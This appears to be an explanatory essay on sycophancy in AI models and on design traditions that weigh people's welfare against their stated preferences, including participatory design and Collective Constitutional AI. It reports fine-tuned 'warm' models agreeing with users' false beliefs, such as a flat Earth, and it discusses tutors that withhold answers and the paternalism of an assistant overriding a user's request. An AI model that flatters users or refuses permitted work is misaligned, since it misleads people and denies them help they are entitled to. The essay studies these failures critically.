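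The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The difference was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. In one example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

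The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, and their accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable.

Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that models learn to connect warmth with agreement from human writing, because people often avoid contradicting those they want to comfort. Ratings could therefore produce sycophancy indirectly. If raters reward kindness, the assistant could learn to agree as well, even if no rater ever preferred a false answer. The experiment supports the link between training for warmth and agreement, but it didn't test whether raters reward warmth. Warm replies can still be accurate. In the flat-Earth example, the original model was polite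 and still corrected the user.

### Training sycophancy away

Developers can reduce sycophancy by training on examples of better behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) left much of the search for such methods to AI agents. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed methods, trained small open models and compared the results. For sycophancy, they worked on Qwen3.5-2B, which has about two billion parameters. They tested, among other things, whether the model gave in to wrong suggestions, gave biased feedback or sided with people in the Reddit disputes.

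Almost all the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy had the model generate answers that did not give in to the user, and then trained it on those answers. These methods needed no stronger model to imitate and no new human ratings. In two comparison runs, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The best method also reduced sycophancy on a test the agents had never seen and worked on a larger model.

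The agents' best methods did better than the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on every problem the researchers had tackled, including sycophancy. But the researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could try repeatedly. The training may also make models somewhat worse at following instructions. The trained models scored lower on this across all ten problems in the study, although the tests were too small to rule out chance.

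A remedy that doesn't use ratings shows that developers can make a model less sycophantic without first finding raters who are immune to flattery, but it doesn't prove that ratings caused the problem. Developers still have to decide which answers count as sycophantic, and for personal disputes the agents' tests relied on a forum's verdict.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. They used Claude Sonnet 5 to create the training data. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The score combines sycophancy with nine other problems, so it doesn't show how much less the model flattered people.

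## Which design traditions put people's welfare ahead of what they say they like?

A student asks an assistant to write an essay due in the morning, receives 1,500 competent words within a minute, and clicks thumbs-up. The assistant looks highly usable by ISO's definition, since she reached her goal completely, quickly and with satisfaction. But if her teacher set the essay to teach her to build an argument, her rating doesn't show that she missed the lesson.

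Some designers have long wanted a standard that a product could fail even when its users are delighted. They have proposed very different standards and disagree about who should apply them.

### Papanek's needs and wants

One of Victor Papanek's first design jobs was to style the casing of a table radio. He later called this "shroud design" and hoped never to do it again. The biographical page *Victor Papanek* quotes his complaint in *Design for the Real World* (1971) that much recent design had satisfied only "evanescent wants and desires" while neglecting people's genuine needs.

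Metropolis's *Rereading Victor Papanek's "Design for the Real World"* places Papanek's book beside Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* and Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Papanek attacked products and buildings that he considered wasteful, dangerous, bad for the environment or remote from ordinary lives. He wanted designers to work for disabled, elderly and poor people. According to GCD Community Resources List's *Design for the Real World by Victor Papanek, 1971*, his examples included low-cost radios for developing countries and tools for disabled people, in contrast to "streamlined toothbrushes" for the affluent.

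In Papanek's tradition, the designer decides what counts as a need, mainly by choosing which problems to work on, before there is a product to test. A designer who follows Papanek would ask who lacks help with writing. A student whose parents can't read her drafts might need a patient reader far more than a machine that finishes essays. The designer would build a tool to do that reading and measure whether it reached students who had no other help.

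Papanek's distinction between needs and wants is harder to apply to one person's request. A finished essay looks like a want, but a student who works nights to pay her rent may need it more than she needs practice at writing. Papanek also argued from cases, which can show that people lack something without showing that a product improved their lives.

### Performance and safety first

Human factors engineers usually work with a narrower idea of welfare, that people should be able to do a job without hurting themselves or anyone else. Bailey's argument for separating performance from preference fits this outlook. For example, Chapanis's redesigned B-17 controls had to prevent crashes whether or not pilots liked them.

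The early bicycle shows that what people like can be a poor guide to what is safe for them. *Design for Development* (Oosterlaken, 2009) retells its history, drawing on the work of the sociologist Wiebe Bijker. In the second half of the nineteenth century, young men raced a model with a very large front wheel. The rider sat almost directly above the point where the machine would tip, so a bump or sudden braking could throw him off. Riders accepted this as part of the sport, and if surveyed, they would probably have asked for an even bigger wheel. Manufacturers advertised that their bicycles could withstand falls.

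Manufacturers made safety a goal only when they noticed that women and older men might buy bicycles too, which led to the chain-driven "safety bicycle". The safer design came from serving a wider range of customers, which suggests that designers don't always have to overrule users to protect them.

A human factors engineer evaluating the essay would first need to know which task matters. If the task is to hand in a text by morning, the assistant performs very well. If it is to write under exam conditions, the engineer would give the student a new question without the assistant and record her time and mistakes. The remedy might be regular practice without the assistant, much as trainee pilots fly with the autopilot off. But Kushner's objection still applies, because someone other than the student may choose the task.

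### The capability approach

Oosterlaken, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, wanted designers to adopt an idea of welfare from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Sen and Nussbaum judge how well people live by their capabilities, meaning what they are effectively able to do and be. They distinguish capabilities from functionings, which are what people actually do and are, such as working, travelling or being literate.

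The capability approach distinguishes between a person who is fasting and one who is starving, even if they are equally undernourished, because only the first could eat. The same distinction applies to two students who hand in equally good essays written by the same assistant. One writes well but used the assistant so she could spend the evening looking after her mother, while the other has never managed to write an essay alone. They could give the assistant the same rating and get the same grade, but the second student lacks a capability that the first chose not to use. The first student's reason also matters in this approach, which values people's freedom to pursue goals other than their own well-being.

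Sen distrusted satisfaction as a measure of welfare. He argued that deprived people often come to terms with their situation to make it bearable, and may want only what seems feasible. Capability theorists call such desires adaptive preferences. A student who has heard for years that she can't write may stop hoping to learn, and may be especially grateful for a machine that writes for her. If she rates it highly, her rating would partly reflect her earlier discouragement.

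Oosterlaken found that design schools still put satisfaction near the centre of their work. Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden told prospective students that satisfying customers and users was among the most critical factors in product development. A research proposal at her own university defined well-being as an "experiential state" whose forms included satisfaction and comfort. She only assumed that these two examples were typical, but they show that schools taught satisfaction as an aim as well as a measure.

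Oosterlaken's method starts with the differences between people. A bicycle that lets one person travel is useless to someone whose legs are paralysed, so a designer has to find out what prevents each person from turning a product into a capability. In Ghana, a team of industrial design students studied local conditions, a metal workshop and the disabled people who would use its hand-driven tricycles. They adapted the tricycle to carry an ice cream cooler in front so that its owner could work as a street vendor, and brought in a company whose products the vendors could sell. Oosterlaken credits the tricycles with increasing income, opportunities and self-respect, but gives no figures.

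For the essay, a capability designer would test what each student could write alone and look for what was stopping her. One student might need help with English, and another might need a quiet hour. The designer would then offer ways of learning to write, which the student could decline.

Supporters of the capability approach disagree about who should decide which capabilities matter. Nussbaum drew up a list she considers universal, whereas Sen refused to endorse one and left the choice to public reasoning. Delft Design for Values (2025) tells engineering students to ask whether people truly need a new solution and who makes the normative choices in its design. These questions are sensible, but they don't give a team building one assistant for millions of people a list of capabilities to design for.

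### Positive computing and METUX

In their 2014 book *Positive Computing*, Rafael Calvo and Dorian Peters argued that all technology should support the causes of wellbeing that psychologists have identified, such as self-awareness, compassion and gratitude. This can mean leaving out features such as a "share" button in a mindfulness app, which may defeat the app's purpose by encouraging people to compare themselves with others.

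Four years later, in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*, Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018) conceded that positive computing and similar approaches offered no way to tell healthy engagement from addiction. In response, they proposed a model called METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience), which takes its idea of welfare from self-determination theory. The theory holds that everyone has three basic psychological needs: autonomy (acting willingly and in line with one's own values), competence (feeling able and effective) and relatedness (feeling connected to others).

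A product may satisfy these needs in one part of life and frustrate them in another, so the model separates six "spheres". Peters and colleagues illustrate them with an online language course, among other products. For the essay, the questions would look like this:

| Sphere | Question about the student |
|---|---|
| Adoption | Did she want to use the assistant, or feel forced to because her classmates did? |
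| Interface | Did she feel capable and in control when giving it instructions? |
| Task | Did getting the essay written this way satisfy her needs? |
| Behaviour | Does she feel more able and willing to write? |
| Life | Is she freer, more capable and closer to other people overall? |
| Society | What happens to classmates who wrote their own essays, and to people who rely on the grades? |

Her thumbs-up mostly concerns the interface and the task. The model therefore gives designers a reason to keep asking her about the assistant after she has closed the window. If her later answers were unfavorable, they might have the assistant comment on her draft instead of replacing it. The questionnaire for the life sphere includes the statement "I spend more time on the technology than I feel I should", which a satisfied user can agree with.

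Psychologists choose the needs in METUX, but users report whether a product meets them, and those reports can be wrong when people misjudge themselves. Peters and colleagues maintain that designers can safely try to increase satisfaction of any of the three needs, since nobody can feel too competent. But the student arguably can feel too competent if a polished essay under her name persuades her that she writes well and needn't study for the exam. Peters and colleagues warn against feedback that feels like "empty praise", but praise from a sycophantic assistant may feel sincere. They expect most projects to also measure the outcome itself, which in her case would be a piece of writing.

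There is still little evidence that METUX improves lives. Peters and colleagues cite an experiment with an exercise game in which researchers switched autonomy-enhancing features on and off. The features increased enjoyment, ratings and the desire to play again, all of which are close to liking. Jeno, Diseth and Grytnes (2021) found, in *Testing the METUX Model in Higher Education*, that students whose digital learning tools met their needs also reported more engagement, learning and wellbeing. But they collected data from their 426 students only once, so successful students may simply have felt better about their tools. *Wellbeing supportive design* (2021) points out that METUX does not include specific design guidelines and sets out to supply them.

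### Slow and reflective design

In 2001 Lars Hallnäs and Johan Redström proposed "slow technology", which takes time to learn, understand and apply, and whose consequences take time to discover. They thought that time disappears when people use an efficient tool, whereas a slow one gives them time to reflect. Writing an essay is slow in this sense, and an AI assistant that writes it for someone removes that time to reflect.

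Photobox is a household device built on this principle. Each month it prints four or five photographs, chosen at random from its owner's online collection, at moments the owner can't predict. Odom (2014) reports that three households lived with it for fourteen months, moved from frustration to acceptance, and used the photographs to reflect on their past. A rating in the first month would have missed this change. But people also come to accept things that do them no good, as Sen warned, and three households are too few to show that the device improved anyone's life.

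Slowness does not guarantee welfare either. In *On the Philosophy of Slow Technology*, Hallnäs (2015) says that the difference between fast and slow technology has in principle nothing to do with moral values, and he gives torture as an example of a slow art. Making the student wait an hour for her essay would not by itself help her.

In *Reflective Design* (2005), Sengers, Boehner and colleagues propose that technology should help people notice assumptions they hold unconsciously, so that they can choose whether to keep them. They want designers to examine their own assumptions too. The team added a comment channel to an art museum's handheld guide, but few visitors used it, and many said they didn't think their opinions were of value. The team concluded that visitors had learned to expect information from experts. A later version let each visitor leave a personal mark on the works they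 looked up. One visitor saw that only one other person had stopped at an object and wondered whether that person was a "kindred spirit".

The same group gave five long-distance couples a small circle on their computer screens. When one partner clicked it, the other's turned bright red and faded over twelve hours. The couples rated the circle in a logbook, where they could also invent their own scales. One person added a scale for whether it was "driving us apart" and gave it 4 out of 7. Another accused the researchers of creating computer dependency, which the team took as a hopeful sign that people were reflecting.

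For the essay, a reflective designer might show the student which claims the assistant had chosen for her and ask which she would defend in class. The designer would judge success by the student's account of how she wanted to use the assistant, including any criticism of it. This uses feedback very differently from a thumbs-up, but it makes failure hard to recognise, because enthusiasm and complaints can both count in a design's favour. Sengers and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that methods for identifying failure were still under development.

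### When help harms learning

Education researchers have a firmer test, because they can take the help away and see what students can do. In a 2007 review of experiments with tutoring software, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven used the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem that students have nothing to work out if they get too much help and get stuck if they get too little. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes this as a central dispute between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery, and proposes to settle it by finding the best level of help for each goal and each student's knowledge.

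A finished essay can therefore sometimes be the right help. A beginner who has never seen a good argument might learn from reading one on another topic, while a stronger student would do better to draft her own and get comments. In either case, the teacher sets the goal, and the measure of success is what the student can later write on a new topic without the assistant.

Bastani and colleagues ran a trial of this kind with Turkish high school students. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students practised mathematics with ordinary access to GPT-4, with a version told to withhold direct answers, or with no AI, and then took an exam without help. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with ordinary access scored 48% higher in practice than those with no AI, but 17% lower in the exam.

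Suppose students without AI averaged 50 out of 100 in both the practice sessions and the exam. Those with ordinary AI access would then average 74 in the practice sessions and about 42 in the exam. A developer who looked only at the practice sessions would see a large success.

The version that withheld answers reduced this harm. But *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that the trial does not show that students using this version learned more than they would have without AI. Protecting people from a product's harm improves their welfare, but it does not necessarily make them better off than they were without the product.

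*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Participants worked on fractions alone, with a panel of tips, or with ChatGPT, which they could ask for hints or complete solutions. When ChatGPT was unavailable for some problems, people who had been using it persisted less and did worse. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, which removed a motive for cheating but may also have made them give up more easily. The effect on persistence could therefore be smaller before a real exam.

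Liking and performance can move in opposite directions in education too. In *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education*, trainee teachers who prepared with generative AI ended with a better attitude to learning than a group that prepared by reading, but designed weaker lessons. The study was not a fully randomised experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

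Some tutors do raise performance. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* describes a randomised study by Kestin and colleagues in which physics undergraduates learned more in the short term from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active classroom sessions. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. It measured

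learning gain = score after tutoring - score before tutoring

and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors. The tutors saw each student's earlier mistakes but not the questions on the second test, so they couldn't simply teach the answers. The researchers also had 51 expert tutors make 2,028 comparisons between AI-written study plans. Such comparisons could train a reward model, and the learning gains offer a way to check whether the plans that experts prefer are the ones that teach.

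These results cover mathematics, physics and exam preparation, where answers are easy to mark. Developers know less about how long the gains last, or whether withholding answers produces them. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a tutor that keeps to Socratic questions even when students press it for the solution. Its developers have not yet tested whether students benefit. They plan a trial that will test students without the tutor two weeks after a unit and include a version of the tutor that is allowed to explain. They also want to find out how much refusal students will tolerate before they stop using it.

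### The objection from paternalism

The designers in all these traditions claim to know something about the student that her rating does not express, but she may know better. Perhaps she is training as a nurse, the essay is for a compulsory course she will never use, and she starts a hospital shift at six. If an assistant answers her request with questions about her thesis, she loses a night's sleep because of a choice made by designers who have never met her and don't bear the consequences.

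Designers can easily mistake their own tastes for facts about human welfare, especially when they control what everybody else can use. Many of them did well at school and find it natural to believe that effort, mastery and reflection are good for people. Papanek disliked frivolous consumer goods, and admirers of slow technology like things that take practice. Sengers and colleagues recognised this danger, describing a designer "standing aloof" and handing down opportunities for reflection.

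A rating can at least show that a designer is wrong, whereas a designer with a theory of welfare can explain away any complaint a student makes. The designer can say that her preferences have adapted to her circumstances, that she hasn't reflected enough, or that frustration is part of learning. Each of these is sometimes true, so the student can't easily refute them. A company could use the same reasoning to defend a product that people dislike because it is bad.

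Welfare is also harder to measure than liking. The student can report her liking with a click, but learning to write takes years and depends on her teachers, health and friends as much as on software. Designers who can't observe her welfare will optimise a substitute, such as an exam score or a questionnaire about competence. A tutor trained to raise exam scores might drill her in exam technique until she loses interest in reading. This would repeat the mistake of training on ratings, and she could no longer object by clicking thumbs-down.

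The fact that no design is neutral does not answer the objection. An assistant that writes the essay on request also influences what she learns, so its makers can't avoid affecting her. But overruling people is different from affecting them, and designers still need to justify it.

### Goals, informed preferences and second thoughts

Designers can avoid imposing their own ideas by judging a product against goals that people choose for themselves. This fits the concept of autonomy in self-determination theory. If the student said in September that she wanted to become a better writer, an assistant that reminds her of this in November is holding her to a goal she set herself.

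Following the student's stated goal works well when the goal is clear and she still has it. But at midnight her goal is to hand something in, and her earlier statement doesn't settle which goal should take priority. Many people start a conversation without stating a goal, so the assistant has to guess, which brings back the designers' assumptions. She may also have lowered her goals to match what she thinks she can do. And even goals she chose freely don't cover the interests of classmates who compete with her for grades.

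Another reply is that a preference should count when the person knows the relevant facts. The student might not want the finished essay if she knew how students like her had done in later exams. An assistant could tell her this before she chose, which would treat her as an adult and give her information that a rating button doesn't.

She might still take the essay. If the designers accept her choice, they are still following preferences, though better informed ones. If they refuse because they think a fully informed person would have chosen differently, they have to guess the wishes of an imaginary student. The facts are uncertain too, because an average result for Turkish mathematics pupils doesn't show what she would lose by taking one essay. Information also doesn't undo an adaptive preference. Someone who has given up on writing may read the evidence and feel that it applies to other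 people.

Designers can also appeal to what people want to want, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires. The student wants the essay at midnight, but she may also wish she were not the kind of person who asks for it. The METUX statement about spending more time on a technology than one should detects a conflict like this. An assistant could let her decide on Sunday that it will only comment on drafts for the rest of the week, so that she sets the restriction rather than its designers.

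Of the three replies, this one gives designers the most practical help, because people can set such limits in advance and later report whether they are glad of them. But a second-order desire doesn't automatically deserve priority. Her wish to be more diligent may come from guilt, or from parents who expect too much of her, and the midnight request may be the more sensible one. Designers also have to decide how easy the limit is to remove. If she can switch it off with a click, she probably will when the deadline is close. If she can't, and her mother has fallen ill since Sunday, the assistant will refuse her because of a decision she no longer agrees with.

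## Which design traditions gave people more say than a rating?

Designers who don't want to guess what is good for people can share decisions with them. Scandinavian trade unions began to demand this in the 1970s, when employers were bringing computers into factories and newspapers. Participatory design, which grew out of the unions' projects, changes who decides. People can still ask for something that is bad for them, so it does not necessarily rank welfare above preference. Value sensitive design comes closer to a standard of welfare because it starts from concerns such as privacy and consent. Designers who practice design justice examine who gains and who loses from a product.

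*User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994) repeats three reasons researchers gave in 1977 for involving users. Users know things that improve a system, they resist it less if they know what to expect, and they have a democratic right to take part in decisions about their work. A company can act on the first two reasons by interviewing people, but to act on the third it has to give up some power.

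### Trade unions and workplace computers

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to start its own research on computers. The researchers planned to study planning systems and survey the union's goals, with local branches commenting on the work. According to Ehn, in *Scandinavian Design*, the union could not use the findings. It had copied the plan from research for managers, who already knew what they wanted from computers, but the union had yet to work that out. So the local branches began choosing problems from their own workplaces and asking the researchers for help. One result was a national agreement in 1975 that required managers to explain new systems to workers' representatives, in language nonspecialists could understand, before putting decisions into effect.

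Ehn worked on a Swedish successor called DEMOS. One of its cases was a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, where the state railway wanted to introduce a planning system called ISA-KLAR. The system divided each repair into tiny timed steps, such as crawling into position and removing a cotter pin. The researchers at Xerox PARC had borrowed the same method from industrial engineering to model their secretary.

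Management gave the union at least one seat in each of its project groups. Ehn calls the union's chance of influencing the system this way "more or less illusory", because the groups discussed technical details but never how the shop should plan its work. In 1976 the union set up its own investigation with 14 members. At first the union only wanted the researchers to check the timings, but in discussion the union and the researchers agreed that the system posed a greater threat by taking the skill out of the job.

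The investigators concluded that ISA-KLAR had to stop until there was an agreement on its design and use. Management officially accepted this position, and repair workers then drew up an alternative in which teams would plan their own work. The union had gained little from its seats in management's groups, and gained more from its own experts, its own agenda and the backing of the national union.

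### UTOPIA

The unions could influence how an employer introduced a system, but they still had to choose from what manufacturers sold. The UTOPIA project, which began in 1981, tried to design a better system for newspapers. About fifteen people took part, according to Lundin's *Designing Democracy* (2011). They included five members of the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, whose trade was to lay out pages and prepare images for printing. The others were mainly computer and social scientists from Sweden and Denmark. Göransdotter (2024) explains that employers hoped computers would let them hire unskilled people for layout and image work.

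The researchers began with diagrams of how information flowed through a newspaper, which the graphic workers found too abstract. They made better progress with mock-ups. In *Co-operative Design*, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues describe a cardboard laser printer, wooden mice, paper menus and slides that stood in for a computer screen. The workers laid out pages on this equipment as though it worked. This let them show what a tool had to do, including things they knew from practice but would have struggled to put into words.

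The group used these sessions to write a list of requirements for a system that Liber, a Swedish state-owned company, was developing. The newspaper Aftonbladet tried the image-processing part, but Liber ran short of money before it had a finished product and sold the rights to a company that mainly wanted the image processing. Unions went on to use the requirements in negotiations about other systems. The project also sent its final report to all of the union's roughly 50,000 members.

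The graphic workers could help design a system but had much less power to refuse one. From 1977, Swedish law required employers to negotiate with the union before making major changes, and gave unions access to the relevant documents. If the two sides could not agree, the employer decided, so a union could delay a system and argue against it but usually couldn't forbid it. Norwegian workers had a stronger right in one respect, since a law of the same year let them stop production that endangered their health.

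Bjerknes and Bratteteig argue that UTOPIA supported skilled graphic workers at the expense of women and unskilled men. Female typists keyed in journalists' typewritten text. Other researchers had suggested that the new technology could let these typists take over some of the graphic workers' tasks, but Bjerknes and Bratteteig found little trace of this idea in the work agreements UTOPIA approved. Göransdotter likewise concludes that the union's strategy effectively kept unskilled workers out of the trade.

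Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupation to a much greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. The unions' strategy may have helped, but the countries also differed in their laws and union strength, so the comparison can't show what UTOPIA itself achieved.

Few companies could have copied the project, because it depended on public money and on newspapers and suppliers with ties to the state or the labour movement. Ehn admits that ordinary businesses did not provide the time or staff for such work. In 2000, Bødker and colleagues wrote that most developers gave "at least lip service" to involving users early. They blamed developers' failure to follow through more on a lack of time and insight than on ill will. They also admitted that in a later project they had sometimes enjoyed a friendly atmosphere and overlooked who held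 power in the organisation.

### Value sensitive design

Unions represent people who work with a system, but a system can also affect people who have no connection with the workplace. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, include them from the start. They define a value as what a person or group considers important in life, and they divide the designer's work into three kinds of investigation:

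- Conceptual: who does the design affect, which values are at stake, and what should happen when they conflict?
- Empirical: what do the people concerned think and do, and does the design succeed?
- Technical: how does the technology help or hinder those values, and could a different mechanism do better?

Designers move back and forth between the three parts. In the conceptual part, they identify direct stakeholders, who use the system, and indirect stakeholders, whom it affects even though they don't use it. Friedman and colleagues describe a large screen that gives a worker in a windowless office a live view of the plaza outside. The worker is a direct stakeholder, and the people crossing the plaza are indirect stakeholders. A survey in the office would show whether the worker likes the screen, but not whether the people in the plaza mind being watched.

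Their completed case concerns cookies, the small files that websites store on users' computers. In 2000, 59% of the websites that collected identifying information neither told visitors they were doing so nor asked for consent, while 88% of users in a poll wanted sites to ask. The team drew on the ethics of medical and psychological research to decide what informed consent would require online. People must receive and understand accurate information about the likely benefits and harms. They must also be capable of deciding, free from pressure, and able to refuse at the start or withdraw later.

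The team then checked how well Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer met these criteria from 1995 to 1999. The browsers had improved, for instance by making cookies more visible. But by default they still accepted every cookie without notifying the user, and neither explained what harm a particular cookie might do.

Next, the team redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape. Each new cookie appeared as a coloured entry in a sidebar, red if it came from a third party and green otherwise, and clicking an entry opened that cookie's controls. Trials with users showed that the original criteria were incomplete. People who are constantly asked for consent stop reading the requests and accept or decline by habit, so the team added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. Counting clicks can therefore overstate approval, because people may click "Accept" without knowing what they are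 agreeing to.

The researchers chose informed consent as the cookie project's starting value. The poll suggests that users cared about it too, but not that they cared about it more than something like speed or simplicity. Friedman and colleagues also published a list of values that designers often need to consider. In 2012 Alan Borning, one of the three co-authors, joined Michael Muller in criticising this side of the approach. They wanted its proponents to soften the claim that some values are universal and to explain the context in which any list of values arose. They also wanted publications to give participants a stronger voice and to make clear when the researchers were speaking for themselves. When a team starts with a list of values, it can interview many people and still hear mainly about the values on that list.

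### Design justice

Sasha Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice* (2020), the field's best-known case for community control, argues that the people a design affects should lead the work, especially those whom designers usually ignore. At an airport body scanner, for example, an officer presses a button for male or female, and the machine flags bodies that differ from its template for that choice, which regularly exposes transgender travellers to searches. The officer is the user and may find the two buttons quick and easy, but the traveller has no control over the machine.

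Designers using value sensitive design would count the traveller as an indirect stakeholder and study the problem. Costanza-Chock goes further and wants such travellers to help decide whether to have a scanner and what kind. This leaves the difficult question of who speaks for a community. At the newspapers, for example, the graphic workers' union did not speak for the typists, who were workers too.

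### What a comparison cannot record

Suppose a rater sees two replies to the woman who quarrelled with her friend. One says "You did what's right for you," and the other suggests an apology but also accepts that the friend "overreacted". The rater may object that both replies judge the friend without hearing the friend's side, but still has to pick one. That choice trains the reward model to score the chosen reply higher, without giving it any information about the rater's objection.

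A participant in a project like UTOPIA could have explained the objection and proposed a third reply, in which the assistant asks what the friend would say. Discussion might also have changed what the participant wanted, as it did in Örebro, where the union first asked only for a check on the timings.

Comparisons are also poor at recording interests that people share as a group. Each graphic worker might have preferred a layout program that anyone could learn in a day. But if every newspaper bought it, employers could replace the workers with lower-paid staff. Adding up the workers' individual choices would favor a tool that most of them had good reason to oppose together.

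No rater represents the friend, but a designer using the methods of Friedman and colleagues might interview people who had been on the other side of such disputes.

Comparisons do scale better than discussions. InstructGPT's raters covered far more requests than five graphic workers could have discussed around a cardboard mock-up of a printer. Comparisons can also include people who would stay silent at a meeting, because a rater doesn't have to argue well or speak up in front of others.

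### A public constitution for an assistant

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried to gather a broader kind of input at scale. They asked people for the rules an AI judge would use to choose between replies, instead of asking them to choose themselves. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative in age, gender, income and region, after screening out people who hadn't read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website for collecting opinions. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on proposed rules, and after 30 votes they could add rules of their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting rules. Participants cast 38,252 votes, and 275 rules remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense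 and proposals they considered unsuitable.

To decide which rules to keep, the researchers first used voting patterns to divide participants into two groups with different opinions. They then calculated

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

Suppose 90% of group A and 50% of group B agree with a rule. If group A is twice as large, 77% of all participants agree, but the consensus score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The cut-off was 0.723, which a rule could reach with about 85% agreement in both groups. The method therefore stops a large group from outvoting a small one. It also drops any rule that one group strongly wants and the other rejects.

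The researchers merged similar rules and turned them into instructions for the AI judge, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They then trained two assistants that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one that Anthropic had written for its Claude models. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it forbade bad behaviour.

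| | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Test of language understanding and knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, in Elo points | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher |
| Resemblance to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | Higher |

The drop in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. The last row is more surprising, because a representative sample of Americans had produced an assistant whose answers were less like Americans' own. Huang and colleagues think this is because the assistant more often declined to give political opinions, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. People may want an assistant to behave differently from themselves, so one that matches their opinions may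 not be doing what they want.

Hired raters also compared how safe the two assistants were. The assistants scored 22 Elo points apart, which corresponds to one winning about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this score harmlessness in one place and harmfulness in another, so it is unclear which assistant the raters found safer.

The two assistants sometimes responded quite differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the assistant with the public's constitution explained why scientists agree that it was real, while the other refused to answer. But the researchers had written some of their questions to bring out such differences, and they had no direct measure of how closely either assistant followed its constitution.

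None of the tests measured sycophancy. The public's rules could support different replies about the quarrel. One rule was to choose the response that is "as truthful as possible", and another was to choose the most friendly one. A rule about reflecting "all sides of a situation" would favour a reply that considered the friend. Participants had voted on each rule separately, and nobody asked them which should take priority when two conflicted. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

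Their method resembles participatory design more than RLHF does, but judging by their sources, its link to design is indirect at most. They cite recent research on participation in AI and place their method between two schools of democratic theory, one that adds up preferences and one that relies on discussion. They don't cite UTOPIA or the other Scandinavian projects.

### How much control the participants had

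The website told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", and their rules did change how an assistant behaved. But the researchers made most of the other decisions. They chose the starting rules, set the number of ideas to match Anthropic's existing constitution, and decided which proposals were out of scope. For instance, they removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing a constitution could not give a model that ability.

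Both assistants also learned from the same human judgements of helpfulness, which Anthropic had already collected. The public had no say over that part of the training, even though a preference for flattering answers would most likely enter there.

Participants could propose rules and vote on them, but they couldn't discuss them with one another or see examples of how a rule would affect the assistant's replies. Huang and colleagues suggest adding both. Unlike the union in Örebro, the participants had no experts of their own, and no law obliged Anthropic to negotiate with them or to release the assistant they had helped to shape. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had adopted a principle from this research about respecting disability rights, but the company chose which principle to adopt.

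The experiment is better described as a detailed consultation than as shared control, though a thousand strangers can't fairly be expected to negotiate like a union. The researchers were open about their choices and published the data. Their experiment was far cheaper to repeat than UTOPIA, and it gave people who might never become raters some influence over an assistant.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic training, but describes it as a kind of majority rule. That description is only partly right, because a majority could not pass a rule that the smaller group opposed. The criticism is stronger when applied to what a minority might need, because a rule that mattered greatly to a few people could fail if most others did not care for it. The researchers also gave every rule equal weight, however important it was to those who proposed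 it.

Later work has addressed parts of the problem. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) combines the public's wishes with experts' knowledge, which could help when people agree on an aim but don't know how an assistant should pursue it. *C3AI* (2025) examines how developers write and test constitutions, and notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model follows any specific principle in one. Until developers can measure this, participants who win a vote on a rule won't know whether it changed the model's behavior.

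In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. Where people disagreed with the spec, OpenAI changed some passages and kept its position in others.

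## Have assistant makers begun to design for welfare?

OpenAI and Anthropic now both write that an assistant should serve people's longer-term interests and not flatter them. Some of the newest models also do better in tests of how they handle personal conversations. Evidence that the people who use them are better off as a result is much harder to find.

### What the companies promise

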